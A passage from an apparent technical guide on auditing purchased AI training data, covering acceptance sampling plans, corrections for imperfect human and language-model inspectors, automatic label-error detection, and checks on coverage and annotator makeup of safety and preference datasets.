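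Parties who prefer ready-made sampling plans can take them from an international standard, ISO 2859, but need the part that fits their purchase. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), or ISO 2859-1, is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer, and part of its protection comes from tightening inspection when quality drops. A single purchase lacks that protection because there are no later batches to inspect more strictly. ISO 2859-2 (ISO, 2020) covers isolated batches, and its plans usually keep the consumer's risk below 10%. ISO 2859-4, also titled *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), tests a quality level that the supplier has declared, and it explicitly covers files. Most of its plans have at most a 5% risk of contradicting a correct declaration.

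### Stopping early

A single-sampling plan always uses the whole sample, even if the first 100 labels are all correct or half of them are wrong. Double sampling splits the inspection into two stages. In one plan from Klie and colleagues, the inspector checks 144 items from a batch of 1,000, accepts the batch if there are three errors or fewer, and rejects it if there are ten or more. If there are four to nine errors, the inspector checks another 144 items and accepts the batch if the two samples together contain at most nine errors. A batch with 2% errors passes at the first stage roughly two-thirds of the time.

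In sequential sampling, the inspector decides after each label whether to pass the file, fail it or keep sampling. For the purchase, a wrong label is 2.5 times as likely in a 5% file as in a 2% file, while a correct label is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, times as likely. The inspector multiplies these factors together as the labels come in. The file passes when the product falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, about 0.105, and fails when it reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, which is 18. If the first 73 labels are all correct, the file passes, and each error postpones a pass by about 30 labels. On average, the inspector checks roughly 165 labels for a 2% file and 145 for a 5% file, about half of the 308 in the single plan.

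Sequential inspection takes longer when a file's error rate falls between the two rates, and it has no built-in limit on sample size. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the sample reaches the size used in the single plan and applying that plan's cut-off.

They compared the methods under two sets of requirements:

| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable rate | 1% | 2% |
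| Rejectable rate | 3% | 5% |
| Producer's risk | 1% | 5% |
| Consumer's risk | 10% | 20% |
| Margin for the confidence interval | ±1 point | ±2 points |

In calculations for batches of 1,000, the best sequential plan needed about half as many items as a confidence interval, which is the source of their headline saving of up to 50%. They then simulated 1,000 inspections of two public data sets whose errors other researchers had already counted. CoNLL 2003 marks names in text, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences, or 6.42%, contained a mistake. IMDB labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 499 of 24,799 labels, or 2.01%, were wrong. The average numbers of items inspected were:

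| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, planned for the acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Confidence interval, planned for the rejectable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |
| Single sampling | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sampling, stopping early | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential sampling with a limit | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

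Almost every inspection of CoNLL correctly ended in rejection. Most inspections of IMDB ended in acceptance under the relaxed settings, but the results were mixed under the strict settings because IMDB's error rate of 2.01% lies between the acceptable and rejectable rates.

How many items the buyer saves depends on the method they would otherwise have used. A single plan for IMDB under the relaxed settings needed 305 items. The less demanding of the two confidence intervals needed 260, and would have needed fewer with a wider margin. Only sequential sampling with a limit needed fewer items than both intervals in every column. Without the limit, it needed 620 items on IMDB under the relaxed settings.

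One figure in the 305-item plan also needs correcting before anyone copies it, because the settings list a consumer's risk of 20% but the sample size fits a risk of 10%. About 226 items would be enough for 20%. At 10%, the plan is practically the same as the one for the purchase.

### Estimates that allow stopping at any time

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If an inspector checks the interval after every label and stops when the result looks convenient, it will miss the true error rate more than 5% of the time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever et al., 2026) presents an interval that remains valid whenever the inspector stops. For each possible error rate, the method places imaginary bets that the true rate is higher or lower. If the rate being tested is the true one, the bets are fair and are unlikely ever to multiply the stake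 many times over. The method therefore discards any rate against which a bet has grown about 44-fold, and the remaining rates form a 95.5% interval.

The method also chooses which labels to check. It predicts how often each group of labels is wrong, draws more from large groups with uncertain labels, and weights the findings to correct for the uneven draw. Poor predictions make the audit longer but don't invalidate it. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the method typically needed 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, while a plain random draw with the same kind of interval needed 814. An older interval that also allows stopping at any time needed 4,021.

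A method that allows checking to stop at any point can still need more checks than a fixed-size sample. On a set of corrected image labels, the new method needed 1,394 checks, against 748 for a fixed-size normal approximation that was given the true variance. For a contract that needs only a decision to accept or reject, the 308-pair plan is easier to write down and to check. The method of Lin and colleagues suits a buyer who wants to adjust the price to the measured error rate.

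*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a related method that is more useful to vendors. It uses a model's stated confidence to decide which of the model's proposed labels a person should verify, and it controls the error rate even if the confidence scores are unreliable. The buyer would still want an independent sample of the finished file.

### China's 96% test near the line

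China's manual test of training data allows at most 4% bad items, or 160 in a sample of 4,000. If the inspector checks exactly 4,000 items from a very large set, the binomial formula gives these results:

| True share of bad items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4.0% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5.0% | 0.2% |

The sample is large enough to distinguish well between a set with 3.5% bad items and one with 4.5%. To pass 19 times out of 20, a developer would have to get the true share of bad items down to about 3.5%. A regulator can't treat a pass as proof that the share is below 4%, because a set with 4.2% or 4.3% bad items will also pass fairly often.

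Any sample smaller than the whole set leaves this uncertainty at the cutoff, but the standard can specify how the risk is divided between the developer and the public. The Standardization Administration of China could keep the sample of 4,000 items and the limit of 160 failures, and name 3.5% as the acceptable failure rate and 4.5% as the rejectable one. The developer's risk, that a set with a 3.5% failure rate is rejected, would then be about 4%. The public's risk, that a set with a 4.5% failure rate is accepted, would be about 7%.

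### When a few annotators make most of the errors

Careless work tends to come from particular people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large preference data set, reports removing more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks.

Suppose 20 of the purchase's 200 annotators get half of their decidable pairs wrong and the other 180 make no mistakes. The file then has a 5% error rate. To save time, an inspector might pick seven annotators at random and check 44 pairs from each, again 308 in total. There is a 47% chance that none of the seven is careless, in which case the file passes with a perfect score. If the inspector instead draws the 308 pairs individually from the whole file, the chance of passing goes back to 9%.

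Klie and colleagues list independent errors as an assumption of their method. An inspector who draws single pairs at random from a finished file doesn't need this assumption, because the probability of drawing a given number of errors depends on how many the file contains, not on how they are arranged. The assumption matters when the inspector draws items in groups, such as all the labels in one conversation.

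A random sample of pairs is enough to judge the file as a whole, but not to identify careless annotators, because a sample of 308 contains only one or two pairs from each annotator. If eight people get half their pairs wrong and nobody else makes a mistake, the file has 2% errors and passes 95% of the time, even though the buyer would surely want those eight people's work redone.

Kern, Thies and Satzger (2010), in *Statistical Quality Control for Human-based Electronic Services*, argued that crowd work has to be sampled worker by worker. ISO 2859-1 likewise says to apply its plans separately to each producer. Under Kern and colleagues' method, a vendor would check all of a new worker's results until a set number in a row are correct. It would then check only a fraction until it found an error, and then go back to checking everything. With a run of 20 and a fraction of one in ten, the vendor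 would check about 14% of the work of someone with a 2% error rate, and practically all the work of someone who is wrong half the time.

That method suits a vendor while the work is under way. A buyer with a finished file can't run the full plan on every annotator, since each has only about 175 decidable pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) estimates that an expert may need 100 to 500 samples to judge one preference annotator reliably, largely because so many pairs are close calls.

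The inspector can run a rougher screen by checking five decidable pairs from each of the 200 annotators, 1,000 in all, and looking further at anyone with two or more errors. An annotator who is wrong half the time has an 81% chance of being flagged, compared with 0.4% for one who is wrong 2% of the time.

### When harmful prompts are rare

Only 1,000 of the 20,000 safety prompts are harmful, so a plain random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them. If the annotators missed 10% of the harmful prompts, twice the rejectable rate, those 20 would include no misses about 12% of the time.

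Rare categories need their own samples because their error rates can differ greatly from the average. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned documents in a standard test set with 16 categories. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong overall, but the rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters.

The inspector can fix this by splitting the safety file by its delivered labels and sampling each pile separately. Suppose the vendor labeled 1,000 prompts "harmful" and 19,000 "harmless". An acceptable file has 20 false alarms in the "harmful" pile and 20 missed harmful prompts in the "harmless" pile, and a rejectable file has 50 of each. If the inspector checks a random quarter of a pile, each wrong label has a one-in-four chance of being in the sample. If a pile passes with eight or fewer errors in its sample, a pile with 20 wrong labels passes 96% of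 the time and a pile with 50 passes about 9% of the time.

A quarter of the pile is only 250 prompts when checking for false alarms, but 4,750 when checking for missed harmful prompts. The misses are in the larger pile, so the inspector has to search it, and there is no easy way to find a few dozen prompts among 19,000.

A separate classifier can reduce the work somewhat. Suppose it flags the 1,000 most suspicious prompts in the "harmless" pile. The inspector checks 500 of them and finds 12 misses, then checks 1,800 of the other 18,000 and finds 2. The inspector weights each miss by the size of its group divided by the number checked, as *Governance by Evidence* does. The 12 misses stand for 24 and the 2 stand for 20, for an estimated total of 44. The inspector has checked 2,300 prompts instead of 4,750, but the estimate of 20 rests on only two misses, and the true number could plausibly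 be anything from 2 to about 70. The shortcut works well only if the classifier flags nearly all the misses, and the inspector can't know that without checking the prompts it didn't flag.

### When the vendor tries again until the file passes

A file with 5% errors has about a 9% chance of passing under the purchase's sampling plan. If the vendor can demand a fresh sample after each failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to 39% after five attempts and 63% after ten. Under the Chinese test, a set with exactly 4% bad items would have about a 77% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

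The contract should therefore allow one sample per version of the file and make its result final. After a failure, the vendor must relabel the file, or at least every part of it that could share the fault, before submitting it again. Correcting only the errors the inspector found would fix perhaps 15 labels out of 1,750. The *MultiWorldBench* rule is a good model because it gives the whole failed batch to a different annotator.

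The contract should also limit the number of resubmissions and make each test strict enough to allow for them. A plan with 415 decidable pairs and at most 13 errors passes a file with a 5% error rate less than 5% of the time, so the consumer's risk over two attempts stays below 10%. The producer's risk at each attempt also stays below 5%.

### When the vendor chooses the sample

A vendor who selects the sample can fill it with 308 carefully checked pairs, and one who learns in advance which pairs the inspector will draw can correct only those. Either way, the inspection won't measure the quality of the rest of the file.

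American rules for farm goods distinguish inspecting a whole lot from inspecting a submitted sample. Under eCFR's *Methods and order of performing inspection service*, officials must obtain the samples themselves before they report on a whole lot. For seed, eCFR's *Sampling Provisions and Requirements* allows a lot sample to be treated as representative only if a licensed inspector or an authorized government employee drew it. Data contracts could adopt the same distinction, so that a certificate based on examples from the vendor would describe only those examples.

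The inspector also needs a rule for choosing which pairs to check. The sampling regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) require every unit to have an equal chance of selection and say that haphazard choice is generally not enough. Someone who scrolls through a file and clicks on pairs will tend to pick short or strange ones, and a buyer who regrets the purchase may pick bad ones.

For a data file, both sides can verify the draw. The parties record the file's checksum, then take a random number that neither could have known beforehand, such as the result of a public lottery on an agreed later date. A published program combines that number with each pair's identifier to put all 50,000 pairs in a random order. The inspector works down the list without skipping any pairs until the panel has agreed on 308 of them. Either side can rerun the program to confirm that the inspector checked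 the right pairs.

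## Allowing for inspectors who make mistakes

The 308-pair plan assumes that every verdict is correct, but a reviewer working alone will make mistakes, and so will a language model and, occasionally, a unanimous panel. Suppose an inspector catches 90% of wrong labels and rejects only 3% of right ones. If 2% of a file's labels are wrong, that inspector will report an error rate of about 4.7%, and the file will fail the plan 87% of the time.

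### How a good file comes to look bad

Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the inspector rejects, and specificity is the share of right labels that the inspector passes. The inspector above has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%.

Suppose a file has 10,000 labels and 200 are wrong. The inspector catches 180 of those but also rejects 294 of the 9,800 correct labels, so most of the 474 reported errors are false alarms. False alarms predominate whenever errors are rare, because the inspector has many more correct labels to misjudge. The same inspector would overstate any true error rate below about 23% and understate any rate above it.

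At 23% the missed errors and the false alarms cancel out, so the total can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether language models recommend items from the catalogue they were told to use. Its judge model made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, but the measured rate was off by only four percentage points.

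### Correcting the measured rate

Write $\theta$ for the true error rate, $m$ for the measured rate, $s_e$ for sensitivity and $s_p$ for specificity. The measured rate is the sum of the errors caught and the false alarms:

$$m=s_e\,\theta+(1-s_p)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

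$$\theta=\frac{m+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}$$

In the example, this is (0.0474 − 0.03)/0.87, or 2%. If the measured rate is below the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which inspectors usually replace with zero.

The parties could instead keep the pass-or-fail plan and adjust its two rates for the inspector's errors. This inspector reports 4.7% for a file at the acceptable rate and 7.4% for one at the rejectable rate. Telling these two reported rates apart with the same risks takes a little over 700 pairs, compared with 308 for a perfect inspector.

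It usually takes less work to have a second reviewer check every label the first one rejects, and to count an error only if both reject it. If the two are equally good and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 81% of wrong labels and reject fewer than 0.1% of right ones. The measured error rates for files with 2% and 5% errors are then 1.7% and 4.1%. A plan for those rates needs about 400 pairs, with a second review of 20 to 30 of them.

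A panel that must be unanimous already has this protection. Three independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 3% of correct labels would all reject the same correct label less than once in 30,000 times. In the hate-speech study, the expert disagreed with 3.7% of unanimous verdicts, which suggests that real reviewers often make the same mistake, although some of the mistakes may have been the expert's.

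### Uncertainty about the inspector

Nobody knows an inspector's sensitivity and specificity exactly. The parties have to estimate them from a calibration set, meaning labels that both the inspector and the reference panel have judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With $n$ labels inspected, and $n_r$ right labels and $n_w$ wrong ones in the calibration set, it is approximately:

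$$\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{s_p(1-s_p)}{n_r}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{s_e(1-s_e)}{n_w}}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}$$

For a file with 2% errors, the 95% margins are:

| Inspector | Labels inspected | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1,000 | ±0.9 |
| 90% and 97%, known exactly | 1,000 | ±1.5 |
| 90% and 97%, estimated from 300 right and 100 wrong labels | 1,000 | ±2.7 |
| The same | 35,000 | ±2.2 |

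In the last row, inspecting every decidable pair in the file barely reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all of what remains is about the inspectors' specificity. Sensitivity hardly matters at such a low error rate, so most of the calibration set should be correctly labeled pairs.

A calibration set of ordinary size can be far too small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%, close to the rates in the example. But three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 9.0%. A label inspector with that record who measured an error rate of 4.7% could not rule out a file with no errors, or one with almost 5%. The study properly accounts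 for this uncertainty by redrawing both the papers and the calibration results 10,000 times and reporting the range of corrected rates.

With even fewer calibration labels, the correction is useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on one data set, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

### Estimating errors without trusted labels

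Without a reference panel, a buyer who has only one label per item cannot work out the error rate from the labels unless they make further assumptions. Suppose that, for a certain kind of preference pair, 80% of the labels favour the shorter response. People might really prefer the shorter response 80% of the time, with every label right, or they might always prefer it, with 20% of the labels wrong. The labels would look the same in both cases. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes this problem in general form and solves it by assuming that the true labels are as clear-cut as the data allow, which would be a bold assumption for preferences.

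Several labels per item provide more to work with. Take reviewers who are equally likely to err in either direction, and whose mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, their rate of agreement $A_{12}$ satisfies:

$$2A_{12}-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

With two reviewers, this is one equation with two unknowns. If they agree 86% of the time, one might be right 95% of the time and the other 90%, or one might be perfect and the other right 86% of the time. A third reviewer adds one unknown but two equations, and the first reviewer's accuracy follows:

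$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

If the three pairs of reviewers agree on 86%, 81.5% and 78% of items, the right-hand side is 0.81 and the first reviewer's accuracy is 95%, which we can calculate without knowing the correct answer to any item. Taking the square root also gives 5% as a solution, so we have to assume that reviewers are right more often than wrong.

Dawid and Skene proposed a more general method in 1979, for doctors who disagreed about the same patients. It gives each reviewer a separate sensitivity and specificity. For three reviewers labelling safety prompts, it works like this:

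1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each prompt's true label.
2. Compare each reviewer's labels with those guesses, to estimate how often that reviewer recognizes harmful and harmless prompts.
3. Recalculate the probability that each prompt is harmful, giving more weight to the more reliable reviewers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose that 5% of prompts are harmful and every reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. If two reviewers call a prompt harmful and one calls it harmless, there is an 83% probability that the prompt is harmful.

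Three reviewers are just enough here too. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: two rates for each reviewer, plus the share of harmful prompts. Two reviewers would give only three numbers for five unknowns. Having as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution, but *InstanT* (2023) proves that three labels per item are necessary and sufficient if each is "informative", which for a yes-or-no label means that the reviewer's answers depend at least somewhat on the truth. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) points out that this condition has to hold for every annotator on every item. Its own result drops the condition and is less optimistic.

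The vendor's delivered label can serve as one of the three, so an inspector could have two independent reviewers label a random sample and estimate the vendor's error rate from all three labels. The inspector has to treat the vendor as one reviewer with steady error rates, though, and that may be wrong for a file labeled by 200 annotators.

### When annotators share a misconception

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose three reviewers share a false belief that leads them all to the same wrong answer on 5% of prompts, and each also makes independent mistakes on 5% of the rest. Each reviewer is wrong almost 10% of the time. They always agree on the prompts affected by the belief, so the agreement formula counts those answers as correct and gives an error rate of just under 5%. Adding reviewers with the same belief would only make the wrong answers look more certain.

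*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a related result for items with several labels each: three noisy labels are not enough if two of them remain linked once the true label is known. No calculation on the votes alone can distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct judgment. The inspector needs an outside check, such as facts someone can look up or reviewers who learned the subject elsewhere. Difficult prompts cause a milder form of the same problem, because they tend to mislead everyone.

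### Automatic error detection

A program can also search the delivered file for suspicious labels. The best-known method is confident learning. Northcutt and colleagues described it in 2021, and the Cleanlab tool uses it. It trains a classifier in rounds, so that each item's prediction comes from a version that was not trained on that item's label. It then calculates a threshold for each class. For example, if the prompts labeled "harmful" have an average predicted probability of 0.7 of being harmful, the threshold for "harmful" is 0.7. A prompt labeled "harmless" with a 0.75 predicted probability of being harmful then counts as a probable error.

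Such tools can be good at finding errors. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) reports that pre-trained language models found them with high precision and far more effectively than an older kind of classifier. Estimating how many errors a file contains is a different task, and an audit of safety data shows that results on the two can differ widely.

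Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, examined 11 data sets for training harmless language models. Their tool, Docta, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the texts most similar to it. A label is suspicious if it differs from the labels of its neighbours. Docta flagged 6.16% of labels on average:

| Data set | Share of labels flagged |
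|---|---|
| Civil Comments, seven kinds of toxicity | 2.22% to 5.74% |
| PKU SafeRLHF | 4.46% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% |
| Anthropic Harmless, with each pair split into two labelled conversations | 15.11% |

The last figure depends heavily on whether the unit is a pair or a single conversation. When Zhu and colleagues kept the Anthropic pairs whole, Docta flagged only 5.4% of them. Splitting the pairs creates errors, because both conversations can be harmful and one still gets the label "harmless". The choice of tool also matters. Pan and colleagues flagged 1.44% of a version of SafeRLHF, about a third of Docta's share.

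To test Docta's flags, Zhu and colleagues asked people to recheck 2,000 comments from the toxicity data, half of them flagged and half not. The reviewers found 415 wrong labels among the 1,000 flagged comments and 189 among the others. Zhu and colleagues report that Docta detected 69% of the errors, but that rate applies only to the 2,000 rechecked comments, because Docta flagged just 4.82% of the full data set. When the two groups are weighted by their real sizes, the error rate is about 20%, and Docta flagged about a tenth of the errors.

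| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the full data set | 4.82% | 95.18% |
| Wrong labels on recheck | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| Wrong labels as a share of the full data set | 2.0% | 18.0% |

As an inspector, Docta has a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 96.5%. A flagged label was about twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so the flags are a good place to start cleaning. But 4.82% is not the error rate, and correcting it with the Rogan–Gladen formula would not work in practice because the formula's denominator is only 0.065.

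The 20% is uncertain too. In a separate check of 200 random comments, a person who had also read ChatGPT's explanations found about 9% of the labels wrong. The gap is too large to be chance alone, so the reviewers in the two checks probably had different ideas of what counts as toxic.

Docta can also estimate noise rates without trusted labels, by treating the labels of a text and its two nearest neighbours as three votes on the same true label. This works only if neighbours share a true label. For the toxicity data, Docta estimated that 29.7% of non-toxic comments were labelled "toxic". That would mean at least 29.7% of all comments had that label, but the share is about 14% by Zhu and colleagues' own figures. The estimate can't be right unless they made it on a rebalanced sample.

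### Language models as inspectors

A language model can judge every label in a file for very little money, which makes the inspector's error rates more important than the sample size. Those error rates can be high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model that monitored automated agents handling transactions and recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it reported no defects, although people confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct this result, because a measured rate of zero always gives a corrected rate of zero or less.

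Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by using human verdicts more directly. The panel checks a random sample of the file, and the model is run on the whole file. Suppose the model flags errors in 4.7% of the whole file and 4.7% of the sample, but the panel finds errors in only 2.0% of the sample. Subtracting the 2.7-point difference from the model's rate for the whole file gives an estimate of 2.0%. If the model had flagged nothing anywhere, the estimate would be the panel's rate.

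A tuned version, known as PPI++, starts from the panel's rate and uses the model only to adjust for an unlucky sample:

$$\hat\theta=\text{panel's rate in the sample}+\lambda\,(\text{model's rate elsewhere}-\text{model's rate in the sample})$$

If the panel finds errors in 2.4% of a sample, and the model flags 5.7% of that sample but only 4.7% elsewhere, the sample probably contains more than its share of errors. The multiplier $\lambda$ reflects how closely the model's verdicts follow the panel's. For the example inspector it is about 0.37, which lowers the estimate to 2.0%.

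Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no verdicts the tuned version does as well as any method can. By their formulas, if the panel checks 1,000 labels and a model with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity judges 34,000 more, the margins for a file with 2% errors are:

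| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Panel only, ignoring the model | ±0.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.7 |

Two of the three methods are worse than discarding the model's verdicts. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in their own approach, which uses Rogan–Gladen. At a 2% error rate, their condition for beating a human-only check requires both sensitivity and specificity to be about 98%. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough, although one met the condition on an easier benchmark. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide. Intervals that wide may be acceptable for comparing chatbots, but they cannot distinguish a 2%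 error rate from a 5% one.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage in one case, when an inspector builds a calibration set with half its labels wrong to measure sensitivity well. Lee and colleagues show that it still gives the right answer if the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in that set as in the file. Untuned prediction-powered inference would turn the 4.7% into 8.2%, because the model flags too few labels as wrong in the calibration set and too many in the file.

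That condition often fails. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark answers to exam questions and measured each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. In biology, the judge Gemma 4 scored 0.53 on answers from one model and 0.18 on answers from another. Using a single calibration for both models could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. An inspector who calibrates on last year's file or another vendor's takes the same risk.

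### When the inspector resembles the labeller

A model that helped write the labels is a poor choice to inspect them. If the same model with the same instructions repeats its answers, it will agree with every label and report no errors. Its sensitivity is then 0% and its specificity 100%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula divides zero by zero.

An inspecting model related to the one that made the labels causes a less obvious failure. Suppose 5% of a file's labels are wrong and the inspecting model repeats four out of five of those mistakes. If it also rejects 1% of the right labels, it will reject 1.95% of all the labels, and a file at the rejectable rate will look acceptable. Correcting with a sensitivity of 90%, measured on somebody else's human-made labels, lowers the estimate further, to about 1.1%. This could easily happen in the purchase if the vendor passed off model-made labels as human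 ones, because the buyer would not know which model to avoid.

The size of this effect is hard to predict from the models' families. In Fiedler's test, Gemma 4 did badly on answers from its predecessor, Gemma 3, but so did Mistral Large, which comes from a different developer. Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on the other model's, nearly the same gap as Gemma 4's. Something about Gemma 3's answers was hard for both judges, so Gemma 4's low score may not reflect favouritism within a family. Choosing an inspector from another company is a sensible precaution, but it can't replace measuring the inspector's sensitivity on the file's own errors.

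An inspector's verdicts can also sway the people who check it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its human labellers could see the judge model's verdict while they worked, which would make the judge look more accurate than it was.

### What to specify about the inspector

The requirement should name the reference panel as the final authority and specify who or what may do the rest of the inspection. If a model may do so, both sides should record its exact version and instructions before the draw, and the vendor should disclose every model that wrote, labelled or filtered the data so that the buyer can exclude those models.

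The panel should judge a random sample of the file under inspection without seeing the inspector's verdicts. The contract should base the sample size on the margin of error it needs. For example, estimating a 3% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 correct labels. The contract should also specify the correction formula and what happens if the corrected estimate is negative, and require an interval that accounts for uncertainty about the inspector's error rates.

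Preference pairs add a complication because only the panel's votes show which pairs are decidable. The model therefore has to judge all 50,000 pairs. To get the error rate, the inspector should first estimate the share of all pairs that are both decidable and wrong, then divide it by the share that are decidable. If 70% of pairs are decidable and 2% of those are wrong, then 1.4% of all pairs are both decidable and wrong.

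The buyer can avoid most of this by checking the preference pairs with the panel alone. That costs about $1,700, and by the formulas above, the example model would save about a third of it at a 2% error rate, which is hardly worth an argument over the model's reliability. The case for a model is much stronger for the 19,000 prompts labeled "harmless", where people would otherwise have to read thousands of prompts to find a few dozen mistakes.

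## Checking coverage, representativeness and completeness

The file of 50,000 preference pairs could be a bad purchase even if every label is right, for example because all the prompts concern cooking or all the annotators come from one town. Buyers try to prevent this by asking for data that are representative and complete and have good coverage. An inspector can test for these properties only if the contract names something to compare the file with: a list of categories for coverage, a population with known shares for representativeness, and a record of what the file should contain for completeness. Article 10 of the AI Act refers to the system's intended purpose, which helps a drafter choose a reference but doesn't give an inspector anything to count.

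### Counting hazards and languages

ETSI's coverage formula divides the number of categories present by the number required, so the score depends on how finely someone has divided the subject. The Aegis2.0 safety data have 12 broad hazard categories and 9 finer ones, according to *CREST* (2025). The developers of the safety classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) wrote a far longer list before they had any data. It has 46 policies, 29 of them about harm, which divide into 2,940 subcategories. Language models then wrote prompts for each subcategory, in 46 languages. The purchase's 1,000 harmful prompts would stretch over these lists very differently:

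| List | Categories | Harmful prompts per category, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis2.0's broad hazards | 12 | 83 |
| Harmful policies in *HaloGuard 1.0* | 29 | 34 |
| The same policies in each of 46 languages | 1,334 | 0.75 |

The file could cover the first list fully, but it is too small to cover the last. If the contract required 50 harmful prompts for each of the 12 broad hazards, they would take up 600 of the file's 1,000 prompts. Requiring the same number in a second language would bring the total to 1,200.

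The clause should count only prompts whose category the reference panel has confirmed. With 1,000 harmful prompts, the panel can check them all.

Equal counts can also mislead. XSafety, the public set that *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) used for training, has exactly 200 queries for each of 14 safety issues in each of 10 languages. Its 28,000 items are translations of the same 2,800 queries, so the Hindi part adds no scam or insult specific to Hindi speakers. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes 6,448 prompts for six places, with at least 200 for each, deliberately weighted towards hazards where local culture matters. XSafety would score better under a rule requiring equal counts per hazard, although Pluralis is probably better for finding local problems. A buyer who cares about this can require a minimum number of prompts originally written for each place.

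### Variety within a category

Fifty prompts about fraud might describe 50 kinds of fraud, or one scam with the names changed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which makes safety data by filling templates in many languages, measures part of this difference by dividing the number of distinct entities by the number of slots filled. For one set of harmful prompts, the ratio was between 0.61 and 0.79 in every language, and no single entity filled more than 0.9% of a language's slots. An inspector could recompute these figures exactly, given the same rule for word endings. Without such a rule, languages with few online resources scored higher simply because their words take more forms. The ratio doesn't measure how much the requests themselves vary, since a single template filled with a thousand different names would also score high.

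A set can also cover every topic on a long list but lack variety in a respect the list leaves out. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a classifier to read a chatbot's response as it appears and stop it once it turns harmful. They organised 478,532 responses by the same 46 policies. In 97.8% of the unsafe responses, the harm began with the first word or word fragment. The classifier could therefore do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. When Lenin and colleagues gave it a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of such pairs right.

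They then added 106,043 responses, including many that start harmlessly and turn harmful. The classifier's average score on six public tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100, though the new data also corrected other faults. Counting the responses with harmless openings would have exposed the original gap, but only if someone had thought to do it.

### Who the annotators are

For preference pairs, the buyer also has to decide whose preferences the labels should represent. Early developers relied on small groups of labelers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compiles the labelers' published demographics. The figures for InstructGPT cover 19 people, with 22% living in the Philippines and 22% in Bangladesh. The figures for Anthropic's early assistant cover 28 people, all in the United States.

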